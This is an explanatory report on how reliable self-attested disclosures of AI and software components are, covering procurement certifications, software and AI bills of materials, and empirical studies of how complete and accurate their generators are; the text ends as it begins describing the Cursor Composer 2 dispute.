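# Self-Attested Disclosure of AI Use: How Reliable It Is and What Would Verify It

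## What a self-attested disclosure is and how it can fail

A self-attested disclosure is a statement that a company or person makes about its own product or activity and that nobody else has checked. A software vendor makes one when it ticks a box on a bid form to say that its product contains no AI from a named developer. The buyer then signs the contract without checking the claim.

Governments, companies and online platforms now collect such statements about AI in several forms. Some buyers ask for an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models and datasets inside a product. Procurement officers ask about AI in tenders, and a few require contractors to certify that they do not use a particular model. Some cameras and editing programs attach content credentials, signed records of a file's origin and edits, to photographs and video. Other trades have older versions of these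 statements. Arms importers sign end-use certificates, and manufacturers report whether their minerals come from conflict zones.

### The parts of a declaration

US federal procurement already had a tick-box of this kind for a different technology. After Congress acted against telecommunications equipment associated with Huawei, the Chinese network manufacturer, *52.204-26 Covered Telecommunications Equipment or Services* (2020) turned the ban into two questions for bidders. A bidder states whether it "does" or "does not" provide such equipment to the government and, after "a reasonable inquiry", whether it uses the equipment or any system that relies on it.

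The bidder is the declarant, the party that makes the statement, and the government's contracting officer is the relying party, the one who acts on it. The bidder declares two separate facts, each narrower than it looks. A company that sells clean laptops but runs its own office on a Huawei router should tick "does not" for the first question and "does" for the second.

Any such scheme must also settle how much the declarant has to know or find out. At present a bidder must inquire before answering the question about use but not before answering the one about supply (Cassidy, Fein and colleagues, *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule*, 2026). In June 2026 the FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes US procurement rules, proposed a single standard for both questions and for several other bans. Under the proposal (*Federal Acquisition Regulation*, 2026), a bidder would review the accessible information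 it already holds, but would not need to commission an internal or external audit or gather anything from outside.

Other buyers require much more. The Department of War excluded Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from its supply chain after the company refused to relax contractual limits on the model's use, as the D.C. Circuit recounts in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Some prime contractors then asked their suppliers to certify a verified absence of Anthropic products after a comprehensive audit of their own systems and their lower-tier vendors, according to Mayer Brown's client note *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026). "Does not" on the Huawei form means that the bidder found nothing in its own files, whereas on the suppliers' certificate it means that someone searched for the products and they are absent. A contracting officer cannot tell from the ticked box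 alone which of these the answer means.

The last part is the penalty for a false answer. Mayer Brown notes that many of the Anthropic questionnaires cite the False Statements Act, which makes it a crime to lie to the US government. The False Claims Act lets the government recover money from contractors that submit false claims for payment.

The relying party's procedures can also make an honest disclosure more work for everyone involved than a denial. Under the Department of War's *Class Deviation*, which has its own version of the Huawei question, the contracting officer may rely on "does not" unless the officer has an independent reason to doubt it. A bidder that ticks "does" must complete a second declaration, and if it then says that it will supply the prohibited equipment, the officer cannot make the award until told of a waiver.

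### Six ways a declaration fails

1. Nobody files one. A subcontractor two tiers down never receives the form, so nobody upstream has its answer.
2. The answer is empty. The vendor returns the form on time with "various" in the field for model names.
3. The declarant does not know. A vendor licenses a chatbot from a supplier that has never told it whose model runs underneath.
4. The declarant errs. A clerk confuses "provide" with "use" and ticks the wrong box.
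5. The declarant lies. The vendor knows that its product calls the banned model and ticks "does not" to keep the contract.
6. The answer is true but misleading. The vendor correctly states that its product contains no model from the named developer, and leaves out that the product sends every query to that developer's servers.

Missing and empty answers are the easiest failures to spot, and a rule can formally eliminate them. The law firm Wiley explains in *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework* (2026) that, under the FAR Council's proposal, bidders would no longer make separate statements of compliance. Submitting an offer would itself count as the statement, unless the bidder attached a disclosure. No form could then go missing, but a bidder that had never read the clause would still have made a negative declaration, a statement that something is absent.

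Disclosure errors caused by ignorance are harder to prevent by law, and AI makes them more likely. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* explains that the act bars the Defense Department from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and its parent, High Flyer. The ban also covers developers that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, companies under unmitigated Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean influence, and "successor AI", according to Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026). Freshfields expects that contractors will have to certify compliance, but a small vendor that built its product on another company's adapted model may not know who financed the original.

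Honest errors can come from an ambiguous question as well as from the person answering it. Mayer Brown's lawyers saw an Anthropic certification worded so that a contractor could arguably tick either box, depending on how they read the sentence.

An error can also become closer to a lie if the organization learns of it and doesn't correct it. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, had to score its own cybersecurity on a scale from -203 to 110. In January 2021 it gave the Defense Department a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that the true figure was -142. The company corrected the entry in June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. Whatever its managers believed when they filed the score, they left it uncorrected for eleven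 months after the consultant gave them the lower figure.

### What a hundred answers are worth

Throughout those two and a half years, the Defense Department's database held a complete record for MORSECORP with a score that was wrong by 246 points. Completeness is the share of required entries that somebody has filled in, whether or not they are true, and a short script can measure it. Accuracy is the share of stated entries that match the facts, and measuring it requires somebody to examine the thing described.

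The two can differ widely. In an invented example, a buyer asks 100 vendors whether their products contain a banned component, and 30 vendors have products that do. All 70 vendors without the component declare "none", and so do 18 of the 30 that have it.

| | Declares "none" | Declares use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the component | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Does not have it | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

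Completeness is 100%, since every vendor answered, and accuracy is 82%. But the buyer wants to know how far to trust a vendor that declared "none", and 18 of those 88 answers, about 20%, are false. Reading "none" should therefore lower the buyer's estimate of the chance that a vendor uses the component from 30% to about 20%.

In general, if a share *p* of vendors use the component, a share *m* of those users deny it, and every non-user answers truthfully, the chance that a vendor declaring "none" is a user equals *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*). Here that is 0.18 / 0.88, or about 20%. If only 3 of the 30 users denied it, the chance would fall to about 4%. If all 30 did, it would stay at 30%, and the form would give the buyer no information.

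The buyer cannot see *p* or *m*, only 88 forms that deny AI use and 12 that report it. Twelve users and 88 non-users who all answered truthfully would produce the same result. Only a check from outside the forms can separate the two cases. The estimate is the same whether the 18 lied, erred or did not know, but the reason greatly affects what the buyer can do about them.

### Why "none" is the hardest answer to check

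Suppose two vendors are asked whether they use AI. One declares that it uses a certain model to summarize documents, so the buyer knows which function to check and which supplier to contact, and can test the claim in an afternoon. The other declares "none", which gives the buyer no particular place to look.

The banned AI might be in a component from a supplier's supplier, or on a remote server that the product contacts only for certain tasks. A programmer might have used it to write code, and the finished program may carry no trace of that. The statement also has to stay true over time, and an overnight update can replace a permitted model with a banned one after the vendor signs. A search that finds nothing can't prove a claim of "none" because it covers only the places searched, though a single discovery would disprove the claim.

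Negative declarations also become less reliable as they pass up a supply chain, because each vendor's "none" depends on its own suppliers' answers. Suppose a product combines parts from five of the 88 vendors above, each with a signed form declaring no AI use, and that the vendors' errors are independent. The chance that all five forms are correct is about one in three.

### Signatures, assessors and machines

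Declarations about software and media increasingly come with a digital signature, and readers can easily overestimate what the signature proves. A signature depends on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. For the functions in standard use, nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a string, so the string works as a fingerprint of the file.

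To sign a declaration, the vendor creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. Its software computes the declaration's hash and combines it with the secret key to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can test the signature against the document. If the test succeeds, somebody holding the vendor's secret key signed exactly this text, and nobody has altered it since. The test does not show whether the text is true, so a vendor could falsely declare that "this product contains no AI from developer X" and the signature would still pass.

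Verifying a disclosure requires evidence that the declarant does not control, and one way to get it is to send someone to inspect. *Software Supply Chain Security Guidance* (2022), from the US standards agency NIST, classifies statements of compliance by who makes them. The producer makes a first-party attestation, or self-attestation, the purchaser makes a second-party attestation, and an independent body makes a third-party attestation. The Defense Department moved its cybersecurity rules toward independent assessment after it found self-attestation an unreliable guide to contractors' security, according to Washington Technology's *NIST Suggests Agencies Accept the Word of Software Producers Per Executive Order* (2022).

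Cryptographic attestation has a similar name, but a machine produces it, not the vendor. Manufacturers build a signing key into some processors. When a machine with such a processor loads a program, it can hash the code, sign the hash and send it to the buyer, who compares it with the hash of the software the vendor promised to run. The buyer then relies on the chip maker and the security of the hardware instead of the vendor's word. The result covers only the machine that sent it, so a vendor could pass while running the banned model on a second server.

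### Why regulators ask anyway

Despite these weaknesses, most schemes still rely on self-attestation by default, mostly for practical reasons. NIST's 2022 *Software Supply Chain Security Guidance* advised federal agencies to accept a software producer's own attestation unless the risk called for more, and not to routinely request the underlying evidence, such as logs, source code and scan reports. Agencies would need considerable expertise to interpret this material, and they would have to protect the trade secrets or exploitable details that much of it contains. Closer scrutiny can also raise producers' costs, and therefore prices.

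Self-attested disclosure is also quick to introduce. A ministry can add a tick-box to a tender within days of a new ban, long before it could recruit and train inspectors, and thousands of bidders can answer at once.

The strongest argument for the tick-box is legal, because a declaration gives a prosecutor a dated, signed statement to compare with the facts. MORSECORP paid $4.6 million to settle under the False Claims Act, which also lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep a share. The whistleblower in that case received $851,000. Starks (2026) reports in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* that the aerospace firm ILC agreed in November 2026 to pay $13 million over similar allegations, without admitting liability, and that its former director of cybersecurity will receive $2.35 million. A declaration that provides almost no information when the vendor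 signs it can still be useful years later, if the odds of discovery and the size of the penalty are high enough to influence the next vendor.

That argument works best against vendors that knowingly lie. MORSECORP's consultant left a record of what the company knew and when. A vendor that never commissions such a review has no such record and can keep ticking "none" in good faith. The False Claims Act does cover deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, but a vendor that has made the inquiry the rules prescribe has a ready defense. The FAR Council cites lower liability risk for contractors as one reason its standard requires no audit. A lighter duty to inquire makes a declaration easier to make and a false one harder to punish.

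## Software bills of materials and secure-development attestations

In recent years US federal agencies have asked software vendors for two kinds of declaration. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a product. A secure-development attestation is a signed form about how the vendor develops software, including, for example, whether its programmers need more than a password to log in. Until January 2026 agencies had to collect the attestation but could choose whether to ask for an SBOM. A buyer can check an SBOM against the product but can learn little from the product about whether an attestation is true.

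### What an SBOM lists

Programmers usually build applications partly from packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that other people maintain, and many packages need other packages to run. An SBOM lists them all in a machine-readable file. Under the current guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), each entry gives a component's name, version and producer, an identifier for looking it up in security databases, and the components that depend on it.

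Suppose a small company sells clinics an appointment-booking program. Its programmer listed three packages in a file called the manifest: web-server, which handles requests; pdf-maker, which prints appointment letters; and test-runner, which she uses to test her code and which never reaches the clinics. The package manager, the program that downloads packages, then fetched three more, because pdf-maker needs image-reader, image-reader needs unzip, and test-runner needs text-colors. It recorded all six, with exact versions, in a second file called the lockfile.

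Nobody at the company has heard of unzip. If researchers find a dangerous flaw in unzip, a clinic with a full SBOM can search it for the name and call the vendor the same day, while a clinic without one has to wait for the vendor to work out that its product is affected.

CISA advises that if an SBOM does not list a flawed component, the customer should be able to conclude that the flaw does not affect them. Leaving a package out of an SBOM therefore amounts to declaring that the software does not contain it. If the booking company's list stops at pdf-maker and omits the packages pdf-maker depends on, the clinic will wrongly conclude that a flaw in one of those packages does not affect it.

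### The attestation form

The federal rules grew out of the 2020 SolarWinds breach, in which alleged Russian hackers got into US agencies through a software supplier. In May 2021 President Biden told NIST to describe secure ways of developing software, and told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to let agencies use only software whose producers attested to following those methods. Two months later the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency published the first minimum elements for a software bill of materials (SBOM), with seven data fields.

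OMB put the attestation into force in September 2022 with memorandum M-22-18. It covered firmware, operating systems, applications, cloud services and any product containing software, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington. Agencies could also ask for an SBOM.

A second memorandum, M-23-16 (Young, 2023, *Update to Memorandum M-22-18*), extended the deadlines and narrowed the scope. Agencies had three months from the form's approval to collect attestations for critical software and six months for the rest. Only the producer of the finished product had to sign, because OMB reasoned that it was best placed to ensure the product's security. The booking company would have signed for its program, but agencies would not have asked the maintainers of unzip for an attestation. A producer that could not attest could submit a plan for meeting the requirements, but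 the agency then had to ask OMB for an extension or stop using the software.

CISA and OMB released the final form in March 2024. In the November 2023 draft of CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form*, a chief executive or chief operating officer attested that the company "presently makes consistent use" of four groups of practices:

- It builds software in secured environments, with separated systems, multi-factor logins and monitoring.
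- It makes a good-faith effort to keep its sources of code trustworthy.
- It keeps records of where its own and other people's code came from.
- It checks for security flaws before each release and has a process for handling them.

The executive signed CISA's secure software development self-attestation form "to the best of my knowledge", under a warning that cited the False Statements Act. Nobody had to sign if the company attached a report from an approved outside assessor. In the final version, any employee with authority to bind the company could sign, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA finalizes secure software development self attestation form*.

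Agencies had no routine way of testing the forms they received. In January 2025, four days before leaving office, President Biden ordered CISA to check every form for completeness and test a sample against supporting records (Federal Register, 2025). The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would publish the results by company and software version and could refer failures to the Attorney General. The checks depended on the FAR Council amending its procurement rules. In June 2025, President Trump revoked all of these provisions in an order titled *Sustaining Select Efforts to Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity*.

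Nobody outside the government can tell how well the forms worked. Young wrote that OMB would begin collecting figures within a year on products that fell short and on extensions and waivers. Neither OMB nor CISA appears to have published those figures, or any count of the attestations that agencies collected or rejected. The federal data catalogue lists CISA's *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts (RSAA)*, where companies uploaded their forms, as "non-public".

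### The repeal

On January 23, 2026, OMB director Russell Vought rescinded both memoranda in M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). He described their requirements as "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also objected that they kept agencies from tailoring their own requirements and did not address insecure hardware. Under M-26-05, each agency decides what to ask for and may still ask for the old form.

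Nick Leiserson, a White House cyber official under Biden, disputed this in CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds 'burdensome' Biden-era secure software memo*. He argued that the rule had used the government's purchasing power to improve software for everyone, and that the repeal left nothing in its place. He cited the official estimate that the form took three hours and 20 minutes to complete, and predicted that separate forms for each agency would cost vendors more.

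That estimate covers reading the instructions, gathering the data and filling in the form, but not the cost of adopting the practices or the legal risk to the person who signs. Leiserson's worry about multiplying forms has better support, though some agencies had already written their own versions before the repeal, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026).

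Security companies were divided. In the trade article *SBOM Regs Rolled Back*, Kevin Greene of BeyondTrust called M-22-18 a "knee-jerk reaction" that made producers liable before anyone had established which practices lead to better software. Another commentator thought it inconsistent of Vought to call the requirements unproven and then recommend the NIST framework they came from. Vought may have meant that only the paperwork was unproven. If so, neither side has evidence, because the only plan to test the forms ended before any testing began.

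### What the rules require now

No government-wide rule now requires vendors to give federal agencies an attestation or an SBOM. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware, and they may require an SBOM by contract. Wiley, in *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026), expected many agencies to keep using the common attestation form until they developed an alternative.

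CISA and 17 partner agencies, most of them abroad, published the new minimum elements for SBOMs in July 2026. The elements "do not create new requirements", but they raise the standard for anyone who asks for an SBOM. The number of fields rose from seven in 2021 to 17. The additions include a digital signature, a hash of each component, its license, and the name and version of the program that generated the list. The 2021 version covered only top-level components, such as pdf-maker, while the new one also covers indirect components, so the list should include unzip. An SBOM's author must also state whether a missing detail is unknown or deliberately withheld, because a blank field used to leave this unclear.

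CISA's document covers all software, but AI products may need further fields, which CISA and its G7 partners set out separately in May 2026.

Medical devices are the main American exception. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required manufacturers seeking clearance for a new internet-connected device to give the Food and Drug Administration a software bill of materials.

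The European Union has gone further with its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most products that contain software or connect to a network. The act took effect in December 2024, and since September 2026 manufacturers have had to report security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. When the main obligations begin to apply on December 11, 2027, manufacturers must keep an SBOM in each product's technical file and show it to regulators on request, but they don't have to publish it.

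The European list must cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies". An SBOM for the booking program could therefore meet that minimum by naming pdf-maker, even if it omitted unzip, the component with the flaw.

### Three honest lists of one program

Companies usually produce an SBOM by running a generator, a program that reads the project's files and writes the list. Three generators, each working as its makers intended, could describe the booking program like this:

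| Package | Reads the manifest | Reads the lockfile, skips developer tools | Reads the whole lockfile |
|---|---|---|---|
| web-server | listed | listed | listed |
| pdf-maker | listed | listed | listed |
| image-reader | | listed | listed |
| unzip | | listed | listed |
| test-runner | listed | | listed |
| text-colors | | | listed |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 6 |

A company could honestly file any of the three lists without knowing that the others were possible. The four-package list would be most useful to the clinic because it covers exactly what the clinic runs. A security team worried that attackers might tamper with the programmer's tools would want all six packages listed.

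In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) measured how much such choices matter. They took 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects from GitHub, made a fresh lockfile for each, and ran three widely used generators on them. They calculated the share of the lockfile's packages that each generator listed.

| Generator | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Syft | 44% | 100% |
| Trivy | 33% | 84% |
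| cdxgen | 99% | 99% |

The lockfiles include developer tools, which Syft and Trivy often leave out, so the low JavaScript figures do not mean that the two generators missed most of what customers run. In one project Syft listed all 2,249 packages that the program needs to run and none of the 4,930 developer packages. Some earlier researchers regarded developer packages in an SBOM as errors, but Prado and colleagues count them because attackers have used such packages to get into software companies. CISA now defines a dependency as a component necessary for another to operate, which seems to exclude testing tools.

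Other differences are harder to defend. Syft skips developer packages in JavaScript projects managed with npm but includes them in those managed with Yarn or pnpm. A company could therefore change its SBOM substantially by switching package managers, without changing its product. Trivy sometimes drops a developer tool but keeps a package that only that tool needs. Generators also name packages differently. When one project used a modified version of a common package, two generators listed it under the original's name, while Syft used the modified version's own name. A search for flaws by package name could then produce different results for the same program.

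The worst results came when Prado and colleagues removed the lockfiles. Syft and Trivy then produced an empty SBOM with no error or warning. For JavaScript projects, cdxgen tried to install the project to rebuild the full package list, but for Rust it read only the manifest and matched about 3% of the packages. Developers of code libraries often leave lockfiles out of their projects, so a careful vendor could file an empty list in good faith.

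### How often the entries are right

Prado and colleagues measured whether generators list the right packages and fill in the expected fields, but not whether the contents of those fields are correct. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also tested correctness in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*. They ran six generators on 3,287 GitHub projects written mainly in C or C++, Java or Python, first in October 2024 and again a year later with newer versions of the generators.

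They first compared the lists with one another, dividing the number of packages two lists share by the length of the longer list. In the booking example, the lists of three and four packages share two, so their agreement is 50%. Average agreement between real generators was about 8% for C and C++, 13% for Java and 10% for Python.

Some of this disagreement is about how the tools label packages. Wang and colleagues counted two entries as the same package only if the names matched and the versions and identifiers were close enough. When they compared names alone, agreement between two generators, ort and sbom-tool, on C and C++ projects rose from 3% to 76%. Agreement between most other pairs changed much less.

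To measure accuracy, two of the researchers checked 100 Python projects by hand, reading the code as well as the package files, and identified 660 packages. Each generator's entries could then be compared with the facts:

| Generator | Packages found | Supplier correct | License correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| gh-sbom | 59% | 0% | 9% |
| cdxgen | 43% | 18% | 15% |
| sbom-tool | 24% | 10% | 18% |
| ort | 17% | 0% | 14% |
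| Syft | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| scancode | none | not scored | not scored |

No generator got more than 20% of suppliers or licenses right. The gh-sbom row is based on only 36 of the 100 projects. The three generators that scored 0% on suppliers rarely fill in that field, so their problem is mostly incompleteness. The sbom-tool results better show the difference between completeness and accuracy. The tool named a supplier for 62% of packages across all the Python projects, but was right for only about 10% in the hand-checked set.

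Incomplete package information is also partly responsible. About three-quarters of the 660 packages had no declared version, and the researchers could confirm a supplier for only 513. A generator that reads package files cannot find a package that the programmer uses but never listed in them.

CISA is more optimistic. In its July 2026 guidance, it dropped the 2021 provision for tolerating mistakes, reasoning that better tools now let recipients expect accurate data. But Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in agreement between generators from 2024 to 2025. Prado and colleagues saw some progress. Slightly older versions of Syft and Trivy had produced empty lists for npm lockfiles, while the versions they tested produced partial ones.

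Both teams generated their own SBOMs from popular open-source projects, so they measured the generators and not the SBOMs that vendors send to customers. A vendor that corrects its SBOM by hand could do much better, but one that sends the generator's output without checking it would probably do about as badly.

### Checking a list and checking a form

Despite these errors, an SBOM is easier to check than the attestation form because the buyer usually has the software it describes. A clinic that doubts the booking company's list can scan the installed program with its own tools. CISA suggests such scans for finding components that a list leaves out. If the scan finds unzip and the list does not mention it, the clinic can ask the vendor about it, whether the omission was a lie or came from a generator that read only the manifest.

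If the company also shares its source code and lockfile, the buyer can regenerate the list and compare it with the original line by line. This works only with the same generator, version and settings. Wang and colleagues compared each generator's 2025 output with its 2024 output for the same projects, and on average only about half the packages matched. CISA's new guidance includes fields for the generator's name and version, which buyers need to tell a false entry from a change caused by a generator update.

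Regenerating the list also has limits. Two generators that read the same incomplete lockfile will omit the same components. A customer of a cloud service can't regenerate the list because it never receives the program, which may change several times a day. Vought's memorandum tells agencies that want an SBOM from a cloud provider to ask for one covering the live system. The agency still has to trust the provider's claim that the list matches what is running, unless it has other evidence, such as signed records of how the provider built the software.

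The attestation form is much harder to check. If the booking company attests that its programmers use multi-factor logins, the clinic can't confirm this by examining the program, which could be exactly the same whether or not they do. Somebody would have to examine the company's login records, which NIST advised agencies not to request routinely, and the company could change its practice the day after the check.

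Biden's abandoned plan would only partly have solved the problem of relying on vendors' own claims, because CISA would have checked their attestation forms against records the vendors supplied. A report from an outside assessor came closer to independent verification, but companies could choose whether to provide one.

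## Bills of materials for AI systems

A clinic can scan its booking program for unzip because software packages have names. An AI model is harder to recognize because it is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on data. A scan can find the file, but nobody can tell from the weights which data the developer used or whose model they started from. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds that history to a software bill of materials (SBOM).

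### Fifty elements in seven clusters

*SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements*, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published in May 2026, is the main official attempt to define what an AIBOM should contain. The seven countries' cybersecurity agencies wrote it with the European Commission. It lists 50 elements, in seven clusters, that vendors are meant to add to an ordinary SBOM. The agencies state that the elements are "not mandatory".

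The table sorts the clusters by what an outsider could check. An outsider here is a buyer or researcher who has the AIBOM and can download anything public but cannot see the producer's internal files.

| Cluster | Elements | An outsider could check | Rests on the producer's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata (about the AIBOM itself) | 10 | Signature, file format | Stage of development at which the author made the list |
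| System | 9 | Types of input and output | Where user data goes, and whether it trains later models |
| Models | 13 | Hash, size and license of a downloadable model | Training methods, the model it started from |
| Datasets | 10 | Hash and license of a public dataset | Origin, collection method, sensitivity |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software installed on the buyer's own machines | Software and hardware on the vendor's servers |
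| Security | 4 | Certificates, links to lists of known flaws | Which protections the producer has in place |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Response time, some security benchmarks | Time taken to resolve incidents |
| Total | 50 | | |

The model hash is the most useful entry for a checker. Suppose the booking company adds an assistant that answers patients' messages, using a model downloaded from a public site. Its AIBOM gives the hash of the weights file and the name of the hash function. The clinic can download the same model, hash it and compare the two hashes. If they match, the entry refers to exactly that file. If the assistant runs on the clinic's computers, the clinic can also hash the installed copy, and a match there shows that the product contains the declared model.

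The clinic can't do this test if the assistant runs on the booking company's servers, because the clinic never holds the file. The booking company may not hold it either, if it pays another firm for access to a hosted model. The G7 agencies tell an author in that position to enter "unknown". Further training changes the weights and therefore the hash, so a hash can show that two files are identical but not that one model descends from another.

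Training data is much harder to check. The provenance element covers who contributed the data, how they collected it (such as by crawling the web or under a commercial agreement), and how they cleaned and labeled it. The clinic could hash a public dataset to confirm that it is the one the AIBOM names, but it could not confirm that the developer trained the model on that dataset or used no other data. Unless the machines that ran the training signed a record of it, the evidence is in the developer's own files.

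No element is dedicated to the base model, the model that a developer started from. It could appear in three places. One element records that a component is "largely derived" from another. The producer element can name every company that took part in training. The free-text description can include the model's "lineage". But the agencies do not define "largely", and they call their examples illustrative. A vendor could fill in all 50 elements and still leave out the base model.

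### Objections to the G7 list

Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, criticized the list a month after it appeared. They wrote the memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Allan Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs for years, and Nick Leiserson is the former White House official who opposed the repeal of the attestation rules. They welcome the G7 document as a catalogue of relevant information, but they make three objections to calling it a minimum. (They also count 48 elements, two fewer than the document contains.)

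They argue first that an optional list cannot set a minimum, whereas the US government's 2021 SBOM elements set out what it considered necessary. This is the weakest of their three arguments, because CISA's July 2026 elements for ordinary SBOMs create no requirements either, and buyers can still write them into contracts.

Friedman and Leiserson's second objection is that some elements, such as "security controls" and "model input-output properties", are too open-ended. This objection matters more for checking than the first, because one vendor could list "encryption" under security controls and another could submit a forty-page policy, and a buyer could not call either answer incomplete. They think some of these fields would need a full standards process before software could read them consistently.

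Their third objection is that government experts drew up the list without an open process like the one in which software companies and independent researchers helped produce the SBOM elements.

They propose a shorter starting list of 21 fields, 12 about datasets and nine about models, in the model legislation attached to their memo. The list leaves out security controls and performance figures, and it includes a separate field for the base model. It also distinguishes a model's supplier, the firm the vendor got it from, from its origin, the firm that trained it. A vendor who can name only the supplier may answer truthfully without telling the buyer who trained the model.

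Friedman and Leiserson concede that four of the dataset fields are hard to fill: the data's original sources, lineage, country of origin and processing history. Many of the largest commercial developers treat training data as a trade secret, so these fields will often be blank for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson would still keep the fields and have vendors record each gap as a "known unknown". The G7 agencies tell a bill's author to write "unknown" for a missing version number or model hash, but don't give that instruction for any dataset element.

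Recording gaps, as CISA now asks SBOM authors to do, would let a buyer see which products it could not rule out if a flaw or legal claim later emerged over a particular dataset. But "unknown" is the safest answer a vendor can give, because showing that it was false would require proving what the vendor knew. Friedman and Leiserson hope that a widely used form, backed by pressure from buyers, would make the answer embarrassing enough to become rarer, but they offer no evidence that this happened with SBOMs.

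Friedman and Leiserson also consider a lighter rule, which would require vendors to keep records of their AI components without handing them over. A government could introduce it at once, before anyone agrees on a list of fields. But buyers would have to rely on vendors' statements that the records exist and are adequate. Friedman and Leiserson warn that self-attestation against "intentionally vague requirements" may give vendors too little reason to collect and keep the data. Laws against false claims help only if the requirement is clear enough for a vendor to break it. With an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), by contrast, a buyer can easily check that the document exists and is in the right format, and a mismatch between it and the product may be a breach of contract on its face.

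The model legislation first gives an official 540 days to settle the minimum elements of an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) with an open working group, then a further 180 days to make contracts for AI systems require one.

Even a complete AIBOM would describe only what a system is made from. Friedman and Leiserson point out that many AI systems now search the web, call outside tools and start temporary agents, programs that carry out a task on their own and then disappear. A list of components cannot capture what such a system does at a given moment.

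### Nearly 98,000 AIBOMs

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (July 2026), Erfan, Ryan and Rahman measured how much of this information developers already publish. They collected 2,942,466 records from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. For each one they ran a generator from OWASP, a software security organization. The generator reads the model's public page and configuration files, writes an AIBOM and scores it out of 100. The models' developers did not write or review these AIBOMs.

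The generator sorts its fields into five categories, each with a fixed weight. It multiplies the share of fields present in a category by the weight, then adds the results. The averages that Erfan and colleagues report give this calculation:

| Category | Weight | Average share present | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.00 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
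| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| Total | 100 | | 57.00 |

The generator then deducts 5% if five or more important fields are missing, and 10% or 20% if critical ones are. A 5% deduction lowers 57.00 to 54.15, slightly below the average of 54.31 that Erfan and colleagues report, probably because a minority of models did not receive the deduction. The 269 best models scored 68.7, but a model with the usual metadata score and a 5% deduction could score at most 66.6, even with the best result in every other category.

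Much of that average has little to do with the models. The four required fields are the name of the AIBOM format, the format's version, a serial number and the version of the AIBOM itself. The generator fills in all four, so every model gets 20 points regardless of what its developer disclosed. The generator also finds a web page and a download location for almost every model, because every model in the sample has a page on Hugging Face. The lowest score in the study was 46.6, which is what a model gets with the worst result in every category and a 5% deduction.

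Almost every AIBOM had the "description" field filled in, but only 211 of the 97,940, or 0.22%, contained more than placeholder text.

Model cards carry the information that most distinguishes an AIBOM from an SBOM. A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model's purpose, training data and limits. The best-filled fields in this category are technical details: the size of the model's vocabulary (59%) and the type of program that splits text into pieces for it (62%). The others are sparser:

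| Field | Share of AIBOMs with an entry |
|---|---|
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Ethical considerations | 0% |

The zeros are suspicious because developers commonly use model cards to state what a model is for, and it is hard to believe that none of nearly 98,000 did so. The generator more likely missed the statements or put them elsewhere. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its way of extracting information may affect which fields appear. The low figures therefore combine developers' omissions with the generator's, and the study cannot separate them.

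Among models whose pages cited a research paper and named a dataset, 49% had an entry for technical limitations, compared with 7% of models whose pages did neither.

Neither the score nor the field counts measure accuracy. A developer who names the wrong training dataset earns the same credit as one who names the right one. Erfan and colleagues inspected 100 AIBOMs by hand, but only to confirm that they had copied the generator's scores correctly. Wang and colleagues tested SBOM entries against the facts, but Erfan and colleagues did not do this for AIBOMs. For training data, such a test would need evidence that outsiders rarely have.

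The sample also limits how far the results apply to commercial products. About 84% of the models generate text, and all are public, so the study does not cover models that companies keep private or sell only as a service. Developers of those models publish no weights, which would leave a buyer with even less to check an entry against.

### Composer 2 and Kimi

The Hugging Face tally has no field specifically for the base model, yet the base model was the missing fact in the best-known disclosure dispute of 2026. That dispute involved Cursor, Anysphere's popular program for writing code with AI.

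In March 2026 Cursor launched its Composer 2 model and advertised it as "frontier-level coding intelligence". In the announcement, Cursor presented the model as its own and did not mention that it had started from Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the weights publicly under a license that permits commercial use.

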